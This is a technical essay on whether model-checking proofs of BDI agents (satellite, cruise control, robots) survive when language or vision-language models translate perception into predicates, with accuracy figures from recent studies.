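Such a filter could make the satellite less safe. If it blocks `broken(y)`, the proof about recovery still applies, but the y thruster can fail without the agent ever finding out. It seems better to let the report through, so that the agent can respond, and to record that the proof no longer applies.

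The hand-written engine had the same problem. It could report `broken(y)`, so the proof about recovery never covered everything the engine could do.

The agent never examines the name of a plan, so this part of the proof would still hold if a language model supplied the name. But when the agent asks for the plan to be carried out, the abstraction engine passes the name to the control system, which uses it. A model that could write any name could therefore influence the satellite's movements through text that the agent ignores. To prevent this, a program should accept only the names of plans that the continuous engine has produced.

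### When new predicates arrive

In the satellite checks, the environment changes the predicates only when the agent acts. A language model usually takes longer to produce an answer than a threshold check does, so its output may describe a scene that has already changed. The delay alone doesn't invalidate the proof, because AJPF also checks runs in which old predicates stay in place for several actions. But if the answer arrives between two reasoning steps without an action, the agent is in a run that AJPF didn't check.

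Hand-written engines have this problem too. An engineer could solve it with a buffer that holds the output until the agent next acts. The buffer should release each set of predicates as a whole, because part of a set could be a combination that a structured check excluded.

However, a buffer that exactly copied the satellite checks could leave the satellite waiting forever. After the agent requests that a plan be executed, it waits until it believes `close_to(middle)`. If the next set of predicates doesn't include this, the agent takes no further action, so the buffer releases nothing more. The 2018 version of the verification software also changes the predicates when the agent sleeps. An engineer could repeat the proof with that version and have the buffer release new output whenever the agent acts or sleeps.

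### Messages, goals and new plans

A model might also reach the agent through messages instead of the shared beliefs. In the two satellite checks without faults, the environment delivered no messages. In normal use, the leader can tell a satellite to join a formation, take a position or drop the formation. The message about a position adds a belief, while the other two give the agent a goal.

Suppose a language model turns operators' written instructions into such messages, and it misreads one as an order to drop the formation. If the satellite isn't in position yet, the agent gives up its attempt and asks for the thrusters to be switched off. It then never comes to believe that it is holding the middle position, even though those checks had proved that it eventually would if planning and plan execution succeeded. A filter on the shared beliefs wouldn't catch this message.

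To keep the proof, the engineer can block the model's access to messages or include every message it could send in the verification environment. The second option makes the search larger.

If the model can write new plans, it changes the program that AJPF checked. Dennis and colleagues list guarantees for agents that learn new plans as future work. Until such guarantees exist, somebody has to run AJPF again before the agent uses a new plan.

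*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI agents that use software tools, such as an airline's booking system. A language model writes a plan in a restricted programming language, and an automatic verifier checks it before the agent calls any tool. In the paper's example, the airline allows a cancellation only if the passenger hasn't taken any of the flights yet. The verifier rejects a plan that would cancel a reservation without checking this, and the model must then repair it.

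### Assumptions that the old code helped to satisfy

Most of the satellite proofs also depend on assumptions, such as "planning succeeds". These assumptions are about what the agent comes to believe, so they depend partly on the translation layer. In the published system, the abstraction engine helps to make them true. A language model might not:

| Assumption | What the hand-written engine does | What a model could do |
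|---|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | Shares the name of each plan that the continuous engine returns | Fail to report the plan |
| Plan execution succeeds | Shares `close_to(middle)` when a distance calculation returns "yes" | Fail to recognise that the satellite has arrived |
| Changing the line succeeds | Withdraws `broken(x)` as the last step of switching the valves | Keep reporting `broken(x)` |
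| No irreparable breaks | Reports a break only if the pressure is below 1 | Report a false break after a repair, so that the agent aborts |

AJPF's theorem remains true in all of these cases, because it has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the agent eventually believes it is in position". But it no longer gives a reason to expect that the satellite will get there. So the claim that the proof holds "however often the model is wrong" is fully convincing only for properties without such assumptions, such as the cruise control property that the car accelerates only if it believes `safe`. AJPF checked this property with every combination of the car's four predicates, so a model could replace the hand-written code without the restrictions that the satellite needs.

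An engineer who wants to use a proof with assumptions has to monitor those assumptions. The system built by He et al. compares each tool's result with the tool's specification and aborts the task if they don't match, because the verifier relied on that specification when it approved the plan. For the satellite, the engineer would first need to replace "eventually" with a time limit, because without one the plan might still succeed later, however long the monitor had waited.

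Assumptions built into a structured environment cause similar trouble. One of Ferrando and colleagues' checks on the cruise control assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Even if the driver always obeyed this rule, a model could violate the assumption by reporting the pedal correctly but failing to output `safe`. For the Curiosity rover, the structured check never supplied "mast open" and "mast closed" together, but a model might output both. An engineer can't rule this out by reading the model's code. A simple remedy is to have the model choose one answer from a list and have a conventional program turn that answer into a predicate.

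### What an engineer can no longer inspect

An engineer can test the rule that a pressure below 1 means a broken thruster by trying 0.99, 1 and 1.01. The rule compares a single number with a fixed limit, so these three tests show how it treats every other pressure. If the limit is wrong, the engineer can change it and know exactly which readings will give a different result.

A vision-language model that checks a picture for damage has no boundary that anyone can locate this way. It may give different answers to "Is the thruster broken?" and "Does the thruster need repair?" about the same picture. Text in its input, such as words on a sign, can also influence its answer.

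The engineer therefore has to rely on testing many examples. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 pictures without a mistake. If those pictures are a random sample of what it will see in use, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. At two pictures a second, an error rate of 0.3% would still mean about 22 wrong answers an hour. If the lighting or the camera changes, the 1,000 pictures may no longer be representative, in which case the 0.3% limit doesn't apply.

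People can see what a hand-written threshold does and predict when it will fail, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than a language model. A faulty pressure sensor can make a hand-written engine report a working thruster as broken every time, while a model that also uses an image might correctly report that the thruster works.

A model's output may also be uncertain, and the original design has no good way to express this. If the model outputs nothing about obstacles, the agent doesn't believe there is an obstacle, and it can't distinguish a clear path from a picture that was too dark. Zheng and colleagues want the interface to include an explicit "unknown", a measure of uncertainty, and a limit on how long the answer may take.

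An engineer could add predicates such as `obstacle_unknown` and `path_unknown`. The robot would then have four predicates instead of two, and 16 combinations instead of four. It would need plans for the new cases. The old proof wouldn't cover these predicates, so AJPF would have to check the agent again.

### Speed and filtering

On the LEGO rovers, even a BDI agent was too slow to process the sensor data, and a large language model needs far more computation for each answer.

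For a car, the delay can be expensive. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second and the follower reacts within half a second, so the gap between them has to be more than 55.1 metres. If a slower translation layer raises the reaction time to 2 seconds, the second part of Loos and colleagues' formula becomes

(2/5 + 1) × (2 × 2²/2 + 2 × 30) = 89.6 metres

and the required gap grows to 90 + 89.6 − 56.25 = 123.4 metres. AJPF's proof wouldn't show any difference, since it doesn't measure time in seconds.

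The hand-written engine forwards information only when something relevant has changed. A program can do the same for a model by comparing each set of predicates with the previous one and discarding repeats. This doesn't help if the model's output keeps changing. When an object is hard to recognise, `obstacle` may appear and disappear from one picture to the next, and each change may trigger a plan. Requiring the same output several times in a row would reduce these changes but add to the delay.

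It therefore makes sense to replace only part of the layer, using a language model just for the predicates that nobody knows how to calculate. A thruster's pressure is already a number, so there is little reason to use a language model to check whether it is below 1. The robot arm already divided the work this way, and Luckcuck and colleagues recommend the same.

### From requests to commands

An engineer might also use a language model for reification, the translation of the agent's requests into commands. The proof does not rule out mistakes in this translation, because it covers only the steps up to the request. In AJPF's property language, `A(car, brake)` means that the agent took the action `brake`, which in this architecture is a message to the abstraction engine.

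The published cruise control has only three such requests. Its hand-written engine translates `brake` into a command to brake, `accelerate` into a command to accelerate, and `maintain_speed` into an acceleration of zero. (If the driver is pressing the relevant pedal, the engine uses the driver's value for braking or accelerating.)

Suppose a model translates `brake` into a command to accelerate. The theorem that the car accelerates only if it believes `safe` is still true, because "accelerates" in the English version of the theorem refers to the agent's request, not the car's motion, and the agent never requested acceleration.

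A less obvious mistake would be to brake too gently. If the model set a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared instead of 5, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need 450 metres to stop instead of 90. This would also violate the rules in Loos and colleagues' proof, which assume a minimum braking force.

The published rules for abstraction engines don't prevent such mistakes either. In the 2016 revision, Dennis and colleagues assume that the engine sends the hardware the processed form of the agent's request, but say this is "not enforced". One reason is that a single request can become a sequence of commands. The LEGO rover's engine turns `turn_right` into one command for each wheel. If a model swapped these commands, the rover would turn left without breaking any of the rules.

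On the satellite, reification also changes the agent's beliefs. After switching the valves for thruster x, the hand-written engine records that x is on line 2 and withdraws `broken(x)`. If a model both switched the valves and updated the beliefs, it could close the wrong valves and still record that the repair had worked. The agent would believe this until new evidence contradicted it, and the next pressure reading might not do so if the same model also interpreted it.

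For systems like these, the safest choice is to keep the hand-written translation. The satellite's agent makes only five kinds of request, which a short table of commands can cover. A model would be more useful for a vague request, such as putting an object somewhere out of the way, which needs some understanding of the scene. Zheng and colleagues list one such translation error, mapping a symbolic action to the wrong physical coordinates, among the failures that can defeat correct reasoning.

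If a model does write the commands, a conventional program can check them before they reach the hardware. A system by He and colleagues checks every tool call this way, even if the verifier has approved the whole plan, because the language model carrying out the plan may depart from it. For example, the system blocks the cancellation of a reservation unless an earlier call confirmed that the passenger hasn't taken any of its flights. In 207 test tasks with four language models, it never violated the specifications, while the highest compliance among the other methods was 93%.

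That is good evidence for checking concrete commands as well as plans. A similar program for the car could require that every `brake` request leads to a deceleration of at least 5, and one for the satellite could require that a request about thruster x changes only the valves of thruster x. But the airline's rules are relatively easy to check because booking systems keep exact records. A program that decides whether a robot may put a box in a certain place needs information about what is there, which may come from the same vision-language model.

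### Is the verified agent still worth having?

One could still object that the proof is no longer worth the effort. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an unverified agent makes a dangerous choice in 1 of every 10,000 situations, while the model gives it a dangerously false predicate in 1 of every 100. Proving the agent correct would then prevent only about 1% of the failures. The engineer might do better to spend the time testing the model.

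Zheng and colleagues' research agenda supports part of this objection. They point out that if the description of a scene omits a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct but wrong about the actual scene. The faulty description can still be correctly formatted, in which case a format check won't detect the error. Customers or regulators may also hear that a robot is "formally verified" and assume that the verification covers its perception.

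However, the calculation treats the two kinds of failure as independent, and they aren't. A translation layer that makes mistakes also gives the agent strange inputs more often. Model checking the satellite's agent exposed a missing plan for a thruster that broke, recovered and then broke again. That sequence is probably rare with a pressure sensor, but a language model whose interpretation changes from one picture to the next could produce it every day. If the agent's figure of 1 in 10,000 came from tests with accurate inputs, it would be far too low for an agent that depends on a language model. An unreliable translation layer is therefore a reason to check the agent's response to strange inputs more thoroughly.

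The separation also helps after an accident. Luckcuck and colleagues propose storing the raw sensor data together with the beliefs the agent formed from them and the plan it chose. In their example, an operator asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it went to a different waypoint. The rover's software can report that it detected an obstacle and show the operator a picture of it. If the picture shows an empty corridor, the operator knows that the translation was at fault. If a single neural network had controlled the wheels directly from the image, there would be no recorded belief to compare with the picture.

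Engineers can also replace the model without repeating the proof. Zheng and colleagues argue that if a new component meets the same interface requirements as the old one, engineers may not need to verify the rest of the system again. For AJPF's result, those requirements are the conditions described above, and a newer model behind the same filter and buffer would also meet them. But a proof that relies on assumptions such as "plan execution succeeds" would need new evidence for them. Engineers would also have to measure the new model's accuracy from scratch, which may well take the most effort.

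Proving the model itself correct isn't currently a realistic alternative. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on a March 2026 research seminar whose participants agreed that realistic machine-learning systems could not yet be fully verified. One speaker said current methods can analyse neural networks with around 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Large language models have many billions of parameters. The participants did think explicit symbolic descriptions could allow partial guarantees even if perception remained unreliable.

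Such a partial guarantee is worth more when the agent's decisions are harder. For the robot with two plans, anyone can check the four cases by hand, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from the camera and the model. The satellite's agent has to combine faults, repairs, changes of formation and instructions from a leader. Its programmers missed some cases even after testing it in simulation and on physical models, and a better vision-language model would not have supplied the missing plans.

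## Fixed predicates, invented predicates and beliefs in free text

A proof about an agent can survive a language model in the translation layer only if somebody can list everything the model may tell the agent. Dennis and colleagues compiled such a list by reading the code of their abstraction engine. With a language model, it depends on what engineers ask the model to produce:

| What the model produces | Example | Can a checker list the agent's inputs before deployment? |
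|---|---|---|
| Truth values for predicates that an engineer fixed | "Yes" when asked whether the cup is on the table | Yes, if the objects are fixed too |
| New predicates | `top_surface_clear(X)`, with a definition by the model | Only once the model has stopped inventing them |
| Sentences that the agent uses as beliefs | "The cupboard door is closed" | No, but it may be possible to list what the agent's plans look for in them |

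### Yes-or-no questions

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a robot with fixed predicates such as `on(X,Y)`, `inside(X,Y)`, `holding(X)` and `open(X)`. To check whether the cup is on the table, the robot's software sends a vision-language model the same image five times with differently worded questions. The model may answer only "yes" or "no", and the software uses the majority answer. If the answers mostly agree, the software also checks whether the view was good enough, and if it wasn't, the robot looks from somewhere else.

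One of the paper's examples has four objects: a cup, a cabinet, a table and a plate. Leaving out cases such as a cup on itself, `on` and `inside` give 12 predicates each, and `holding` and `open` give 4 each. These 32 predicates have about 4.3 billion subsets. A fifth object would bring the total to 50 predicates, with about 1.1 quadrillion subsets. If the robot may come across any number of objects, no finite list can cover every predicate, even with only four kinds. An engineer could cap the number of objects and give them neutral names such as `object1`.

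Some models produce numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics*, built an agent that uses a building's sensor records to work out whether a room was occupied and by how many people. It is meant for investigations in which some sensors have failed or been disabled. In the translation layer, a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicts the number of people at each point in time and gives a confidence score. The agent runs in Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, and receives both numbers and any available sensor readings. If the confidence is high, it accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it applies symbolic rules to the readings or declines to answer.

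An engineer knows in advance what kinds of information this agent will get, but a checker can't try every possible confidence score. If the agent only compares the score with a limit, the engineer can move that comparison into the translation layer and give the agent a predicate such as `high_confidence`. The sensor readings would need the same treatment, which the satellite's abstraction engine already applied to fuel pressure.

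### From a chat message to a belief

In 2025, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, presented ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing Jason agents in ordinary language. A sentence reaches an agent in four steps:

1. ChatBDI asks the agent for its lexicon, which includes its current beliefs and the beliefs that its plans mention.
2. A small neural network converts the sentence and each lexicon entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
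3. ChatBDI picks the entry closest to the sentence. If none is close enough, the user sees "Message not understood".
4. A language model rewrites this entry to fit the sentence and chooses the type of message. A "tell" message adds a belief, an "achieve" message adds a goal, and an "ask" message requests information.

For example, suppose an agent called Maria already believes `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`, and a user tells her about a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. The new belief should be `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.

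The third step limits the predicates to names that the agent knows but leaves the arguments open for the language model to fill in. A single placeholder, like the one for the satellite's plan names, wouldn't work for an auctioneer, who has to compare prices.

Even the limit on names isn't strict, because the published algorithm doesn't check that the language model kept the name it was given. In tests, the models sometimes changed it. The model can also choose the wrong message type and so turn information into a goal.

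Gatti and colleagues tested the steps separately on 229 sentences from ten domains, including banking and cooking. On average, ChatBDI found the right lexicon entry 82.9% of the time and the right type of message 63.6% of the time. The content was exactly right in only 25.2% of cases, even though the models had been shown entries with the correct predicate name. Some of these errors were wrong capitals or quotation marks, which a conventional program could often correct. Left uncorrected, a wrong capital can change the meaning, because AgentSpeak treats a word that starts with a capital as a variable, so `Paris` would match any city.

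The experiments used small models on a laptop, and the best of them got 45% of the contents right. Today's large models would probably do much better, but it would still be impossible to list the agent's possible inputs unless ChatBDI had a filter that accepted only certain message types, names and arguments.

ChatBDI also adds plans to each agent when it starts, so that the agent can share its lexicon and report messages it can't process. A checker could include these plans, since they are known in advance. But Gatti and colleagues want users to teach agents new plans by describing them, and each new plan would require another check.

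### How SkillWrapper invents a predicate

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates. Its robot has a set of skills, such as picking up, stacking and cutting, and can observe whether each attempt succeeds, but it doesn't know in advance when a skill will work. SkillWrapper has the robot try sequences of skills and saves the images from before and after each attempt. From these, it learns rules for what must be true before a skill can work and what the skill changes. A conventional planner then uses the rules to solve new tasks.

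SkillWrapper asks for a new predicate in two situations:

- One attempt at a skill succeeded and another failed, but the current rules predict that both should have succeeded.
- A successful attempt and a failed attempt at the same skill look the same in terms of which predicates changed.

Suppose the robot can pick up a slice of bread from the table, but fails when there is lettuce on top of the bread. If its only predicates are "the gripper is empty" and "the bread is on the table", they have the same values before both attempts. SkillWrapper shows the two cases to a vision-language model (GPT-5 in the experiments) and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. In the simulated kitchen, one predicate it obtained was `top_surface_clear`, which means that no object rests directly on top of this one.

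The proposal then has to pass a test. The model judges whether the new predicate is true in the saved images, and SkillWrapper learns a trial set of rules that includes it. For predicates about when a skill will work, the score is

(successes the rules allow + failures the rules exclude) / all attempts

In a hypothetical example, the robot succeeds 12 times and fails 8 times. If the trial rules allow 11 of the successes and exclude 7 of the failures, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. SkillWrapper keeps the predicate if the score is above a threshold chosen by experiment. Since the score uses all the attempts, a few misjudged images won't necessarily make SkillWrapper reject a good predicate.

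The published lists contain 9 invented predicates for the kitchen, 6 for a robot arm and 12 for a robot with two arms.

Yang and colleagues also prove that once SkillWrapper has resolved every conflicting pair of attempts, its rules agree with all recorded attempts. This is a much weaker guarantee than AJPF's, because it doesn't cover attempts the robot hasn't made. In a second theorem, they prove that the average error approaches zero as the robot gathers more data, but they assume that the model evaluates every predicate correctly.

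### What would need checking again

SkillWrapper doesn't use a BDI agent. If an engineer added its invented predicates to one, several parts of the verification would have to be repeated or extended:

- **Inputs:** With four objects that the robot can pick up, `top_surface_clear` counts as 4 predicates and multiplies the number of subsets by 16. `stacked_on`, which relates two objects, counts as 12 and multiplies it by 4,096.
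- **Plans:** A new predicate is useful only if some plan responds to it, so the agent's program has to change as well. SkillWrapper relearns its rules after each round, which may also change rules that somebody has already checked.
- **Combinations:** The robot with two arms has both `Closed` and `LidOff`. These are meant to be opposites, but the model judges each by its own definition and could say that both are true, which is the same problem as with the rover's mast.
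- **Properties:** The old formulas don't mention the new predicate. Somebody has to decide whether to require, for example, that the robot never tries to pick up an object unless it believes the top is clear.
- **Accuracy:** Tests of the old predicates say little about how well the model will judge the new one.

Once the engineer had updated the program and the verification environment, AJPF could repeat the search automatically, though slowly. A person would have to write the properties and test the accuracy.

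If the robot invents predicates only during development, engineers can freeze the list and do all this once. SkillWrapper could work this way. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had the robot arm learn in three small environments and then used the resulting rules in a larger one.

Inventing predicates during operation is harder to reconcile with a proof. *TANDEM* (2026) describes a robot planner whose plans can include steps for a person to carry out by remote control. A vision-language model writes the descriptions of these steps and any new predicates they need, such as `IsOpen(x)`, defined as "x is open". The model later checks images against this definition. A verified agent that gained such a predicate during a job would have to ignore it until somebody had repeated the verification, or carry on without the proof.

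### Beliefs as sentences

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) uses natural-language sentences as beliefs instead of symbolic predicates. Its agent, NatBDI, acts in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. After each action, NatBDI receives a description of its surroundings, splits it into sentences and stores each one as a belief, replacing all the old ones. Replacing every belief works because ScienceWorld describes the agent's whole location every time, whereas a robot's camera usually shows only part of it.

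Developers write the plans in structured English. One plan for getting a metal pot applies if "you are in the kitchen" and "you see the cupboard closed". To decide whether the beliefs satisfy these conditions, NatBDI uses a language model trained to judge textual entailment, meaning whether a reader of one sentence would accept that another is true. With B for the set of beliefs and C for the plan's conditions, the rule is:

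The plan applies if, for every c in C, there is some b in B that entails c.

The belief "this room is called the kitchen" satisfies the first condition, and a sentence about a closed cupboard door satisfies the second. If no belief entails a condition, NatBDI treats the condition as false.

The number of possible sentences is unlimited, so a checker can't list the beliefs. But the plans contain only a finite number of conditions, and the agent's choice of plan depends on which conditions the entailment model accepts. A checker could therefore treat each condition as a true-or-false predicate, so the two conditions for the metal pot would give four cases. The text and the entailment model would then become part of the translation layer, and "the agent believes it is in the kitchen" would mean that the entailment model had accepted this condition. Ichida and colleagues don't propose this, and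 it would cover only part of their agent. When no plan applies, a neural network trained by trial and error chooses an action based on the text, and its choice can't be predicted from a list of conditions.

The agent's performance depends heavily on the entailment model. With the same plans, its average score on a melting task was 0.23 with the smallest of three models, 0.33 with the next and 0.67 with the largest. All three are tiny by current standards. A proof that treated the conditions as predicates would be the same whichever model was used.

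One reason to store beliefs as sentences is that people can read them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a review of agents old and new, says this brings the agent's mental state closer to ours than "dry symbolic literals" do. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a brief for a student project, suggests combining the idea with established BDI languages by rebuilding NatBDI in Jason, Gwendolen or a simpler language.

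### Structured beliefs without a fixed list

A belief can be structured even if nobody knows in advance what it will contain. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent developed at the University of Utah that answers questions using web searches and calculations. A language model reads each question and writes two kinds of beliefs. "Schema beliefs" are general sentences, such as "task requires computing a ratio", that help the agent find a suitable plan. "Ground beliefs" are specific facts, each with a value, a unit, a source and a name that the model invents.

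If no stored plan is suitable, the model writes a new one. By default, it also reviews the stored plans after every three completed tasks, and may rewrite or delete them. So the agent has no fixed list of inputs or plans to check before deployment. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, also describes using generative AI to give BDI agents new plans.

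The Utah agent checks each step of a plan against a condition that should be true afterwards, but about 90% of these conditions only require that a belief with a certain name exists. One of the paper's questions is how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The plan has a step that looks up his pace and saves it as `denominator`, and the check is whether `denominator` is known. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead, and a check of this kind would accept that number too. The check also fails if a step saves the right value under an unexpected name, and later steps may then never start.

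One could still prove things about the fixed program around the language model. For example, one might prove that the agent never accepts a step with this kind of check unless a belief with the required name exists. That would help with debugging but would reveal very little about how the agent behaves.

### Are open vocabularies worth it?

The best argument for letting a model go beyond a fixed list of predicates is that engineers can't anticipate every situation. If a rescue robot has no predicate for a gas leak, even a perfect vision-language model can't report one to it.

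Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that missing predicates hurt planning. They compared SkillWrapper with a version restricted to the kitchen simulator's eight built-in predicates. That version always had the correct truth values for the eight, but none of them expressed that an object had nothing on top of it. Its plans therefore included taking objects from the bottom of a stack. The restricted version solved 22% of the hard problems, while SkillWrapper solved 40%.

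However, an expert's hand-written predicates and rules did better than both, with 58%. The expert also used eight predicates, but one of them was "has nothing on top". So the experiment shows that having the right predicates matters and that a model can find some of them when no expert is available, but it doesn't show that the list has to stay open.

Extra predicates can also do harm. In the kitchen, Yang and colleagues found that a single unnecessary predicate, `on_cutting_board`, split the robot's experience into groups too small to learn from. The resulting rules included irrelevant conditions.

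An open vocabulary has a more basic limitation for a BDI agent. If a model invents the predicate `gas_leak` and no plan mentions it, the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Free text helps somewhat, because an unexpected wording can still satisfy a condition in an existing plan, but the agent can't respond to a danger that none of its plans cover. To get the full benefit of an open vocabulary, the model would have to write new plans as well, and then little of the verified program would remain.

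A simpler option is to add one general predicate, such as `unlisted_danger`, and a plan to stop and call for help. The model could send a free-text description to a human operator without giving it to the agent. The extra predicate would double the number of subsets once, and AJPF could check the agent's response to it before deployment. The robot would have no specific plan for a gas leak, but it would at least stop. It might also stop too often if the model reported danger too readily.

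### How common is each choice?

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, surveyed 98 works, about half of which use large language models. They don't record whether the vocabulary is fixed, but they do record the format of the beliefs. Their table of 46 works on representing beliefs breaks down as follows:

| Format of the beliefs | Works |
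|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 18 |
| Vectors (lists of numbers, often inside a neural network) | 18 |
| Bayesian networks | 4 |
| Knowledge graphs | 3 |
| Other or undefined | 3 |

So 36 of the 46 use ordinary language or vectors, neither of which normally gives a checker a finite list of predicates. Beliefs in an established agent language such as Jason or GOAL are more common in the survey's smaller groups, appearing in 3 of the 8 works on sensing and 3 of the 7 on revising beliefs.

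These figures probably make BDI agents look more open than they are, because Agiollo and Omicini included many language-model agents whose developers never called them BDI agents. But the survey suggests that few researchers are working on the combination that would best suit model checking, in which a learned model supplies predicates to a conventional BDI program. It found no general framework for connecting modern machine-learned sensing to languages such as Jason, so developers have to build the connection themselves.

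## How accurately models assign truth values to predicates

AJPF's proof can hold even if a vision-language model gets every predicate wrong, but a robot that relied on it would be useless. Few researchers have connected these models to a conventional BDI program, so the closest measurements of their accuracy come from robot planning. In that work, a model takes an image and labels each predicate true or false, a task known as grounding. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the state those predicates describe to a goal.

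The model would do the same task if it supplied predicates to a BDI agent, so its accuracy should carry over to scenes like those in these studies, which are mostly blocks, kitchens and tabletops, not roads or orbits. The planners' success rates carry over less well because a planner works out a long sequence of actions from the complete list of predicates, and one mistake in the list can ruin the sequence. A BDI agent chooses its next step using only the predicates in its plans' guards, and it soon receives updated predicates.

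The newest models the studies tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro and a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, and none of the studies used a model from late 2026. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but it is hard to guess how many fewer.

### GPT-5 and a sponge

Yang and colleagues measured how accurately GPT-5 judged whether predicates invented by SkillWrapper were true for two real robots. The first was a single Franka arm at a table with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. It had 6 predicates, which became 11 when applied to specific objects. The second robot had two Kuka arms and spread peanut butter on bread, with 12 predicates that became 13. The researchers checked the model's answers against the images by hand, and counted a predicate such as `holding` as correct for an image only if the model was right about every object it could apply to.

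On average, GPT-5 was right 86.7% of the time for the Franka arm and 98.5% for the two-armed robot. The mistakes were concentrated in a few predicates:

| Robot | Predicate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | `gripper_empty` | 60% |
| | `holding` | 60% |
| | The other four | 100% |
| Two Kuka arms | `Coated` (the knife has peanut butter on it) | 88.3% |
| | `OpenableOnTable` (the jar is on the table) | 96.7% |
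| | `InContainer` and `SpreadOn` | 98.3% each |
| | The other eight | 100% |

Yang and colleagues traced the Franka arm's mistakes to the sponge, possibly because its colour was too similar to the background. They suspect the lighting caused the mistakes with the knife.

GPT-5's accuracy also varied with the conditions. It made no mistakes with the camera close to the Franka arm, but from farther away it was right about the gripper 80% of the time. In heavy shadow, its accuracy on whether the knife was in a container fell to 73.3%. When the objects changed, the model could mistake a small plate for a saucer and then misjudge whether the teapot was on the plate. Each test used only a handful of arrangements, so the percentages are rough. Still, the 98.5% average does not show how much heavy shadow can reduce accuracy.

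Different models may fail on different predicates. On five images of the Franka arm, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B was right every time about whether the gripper was empty, while GPT-5 was right on three. But Qwen3-VL made a mistake about whether the plate was dirty, and GPT-5 didn't.

GPT-5 was also significantly less accurate when it had to answer in a fixed format straight away, so SkillWrapper lets it answer freely and then asks it for a summary. An engineer who restricts a model's output to enforce a vocabulary could likewise restrict only the summary.

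### Blocks and household tasks

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open models and three OpenAI models in two simulated worlds. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange coloured blocks stacked in columns. In the household world, a mobile robot does jobs such as putting books on a shelf. A template turns each predicate into a question, so `holding(bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The model first answers questions about the whole visible scene. It then answers further questions before each action, to check that the action is possible, and after each action, to check that it worked.

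The best models handled the blocks well. InternVL3 78B, an open model, scored between 95% and 100% on all five Blocksworld predicates at every level of difficulty when it reasoned in writing before answering. The household world was much harder. These are the results for its simplest tasks, without written reasoning:

| Predicate | GPT-5.2 | InternVL3 78B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `holding` | 86% | 89% | 95% |
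| `ontop` | 84% | 77% | 83% |
| `inside` | 67% | 82% | 75% |
| `open` | 59% | 38% | 60% |
| `nextto` | 52% | 59% | 79% |
| `reachable` | 49% | 76% | 35% |

The models did not all answer the same questions, because each model's earlier answers affected what the robot did and therefore which questions came next. Small differences between the columns therefore don't mean much, but some of the scores are remarkably low. Random guessing would score 50%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored so far below that on `reachable` that random errors can't explain it. The model must have been making the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

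Averaged over the five best open models, the planner solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks but only 5% of the household tasks. When the same models chose the actions directly, without a planner, they solved 9% of the Blocksworld tasks and 34% of the household tasks. Task success is a poor measure of how well a model reads a scene, so the higher household score doesn't show that the models saw those scenes more clearly. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, it still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same as with real images. Knowing what people usually do with books and shelves was apparently enough.

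### Missed predicates and false ones

Accuracy can overstate how well a model performs because most predicates are false at any given moment. With five blocks, there are 20 predicates of the form `on(X,Y)`, and at most four of them can be true at once. A model that always answered "no" would be right at least 80% of the time.

Two other measures avoid this problem by ignoring predicates that are false and that the model doesn't report:

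- Precision is the share of the reported predicates that are true.
- Recall is the share of the true predicates that the model reports.

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, measured both for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. The models had to write a complete formal description of a scene and a goal for a planner. Some scenes were simulated, and others were real stacks of blocks that a camera on a robot arm photographed from four angles. The photographs had blur and blocks that hid one another.

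In one set-up, GPT-5.2 described the starting scenes with a precision of 89% and a recall of 80%. For every 100 true predicates, it reported about 80 and added about 10 false ones. Recall was lower than precision in every set-up, so the models left out true predicates more often than they added false ones. For example, if a block is on the table with nothing on top of it, the planner needs both `ontable` and `clear`, but the models often gave only one.

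He and colleagues tried to reduce these omissions by listing every possible predicate and having the model mark each one true or false, either all in one request or in a separate request for each predicate. Neither version did better than the simpler methods.

For a BDI agent, the harm from an omission depends on how the engineer words the predicate. If a model fails to report `obstacle`, the robot may drive into a box. If it fails to report `path_clear`, a robot that moves only when it believes the path is clear will stop for no reason. Since models seem more prone to omissions than to false reports, it makes sense to choose predicates whose absence leads to the cautious action. This won't prevent every accident, because about a tenth of the predicates that GPT-5.2 reported were false.

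Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026), in *SYMBOLIZER*, report higher scores. In their system, the model first lists the objects in the scene and then builds predicates by choosing names from this list. The software restricts the output so that the model can't produce a malformed predicate. They tested three models in April 2026, giving each three worked examples, and scored the results with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

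F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. These are some of the scores for predicates:

| Scenes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real blocks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
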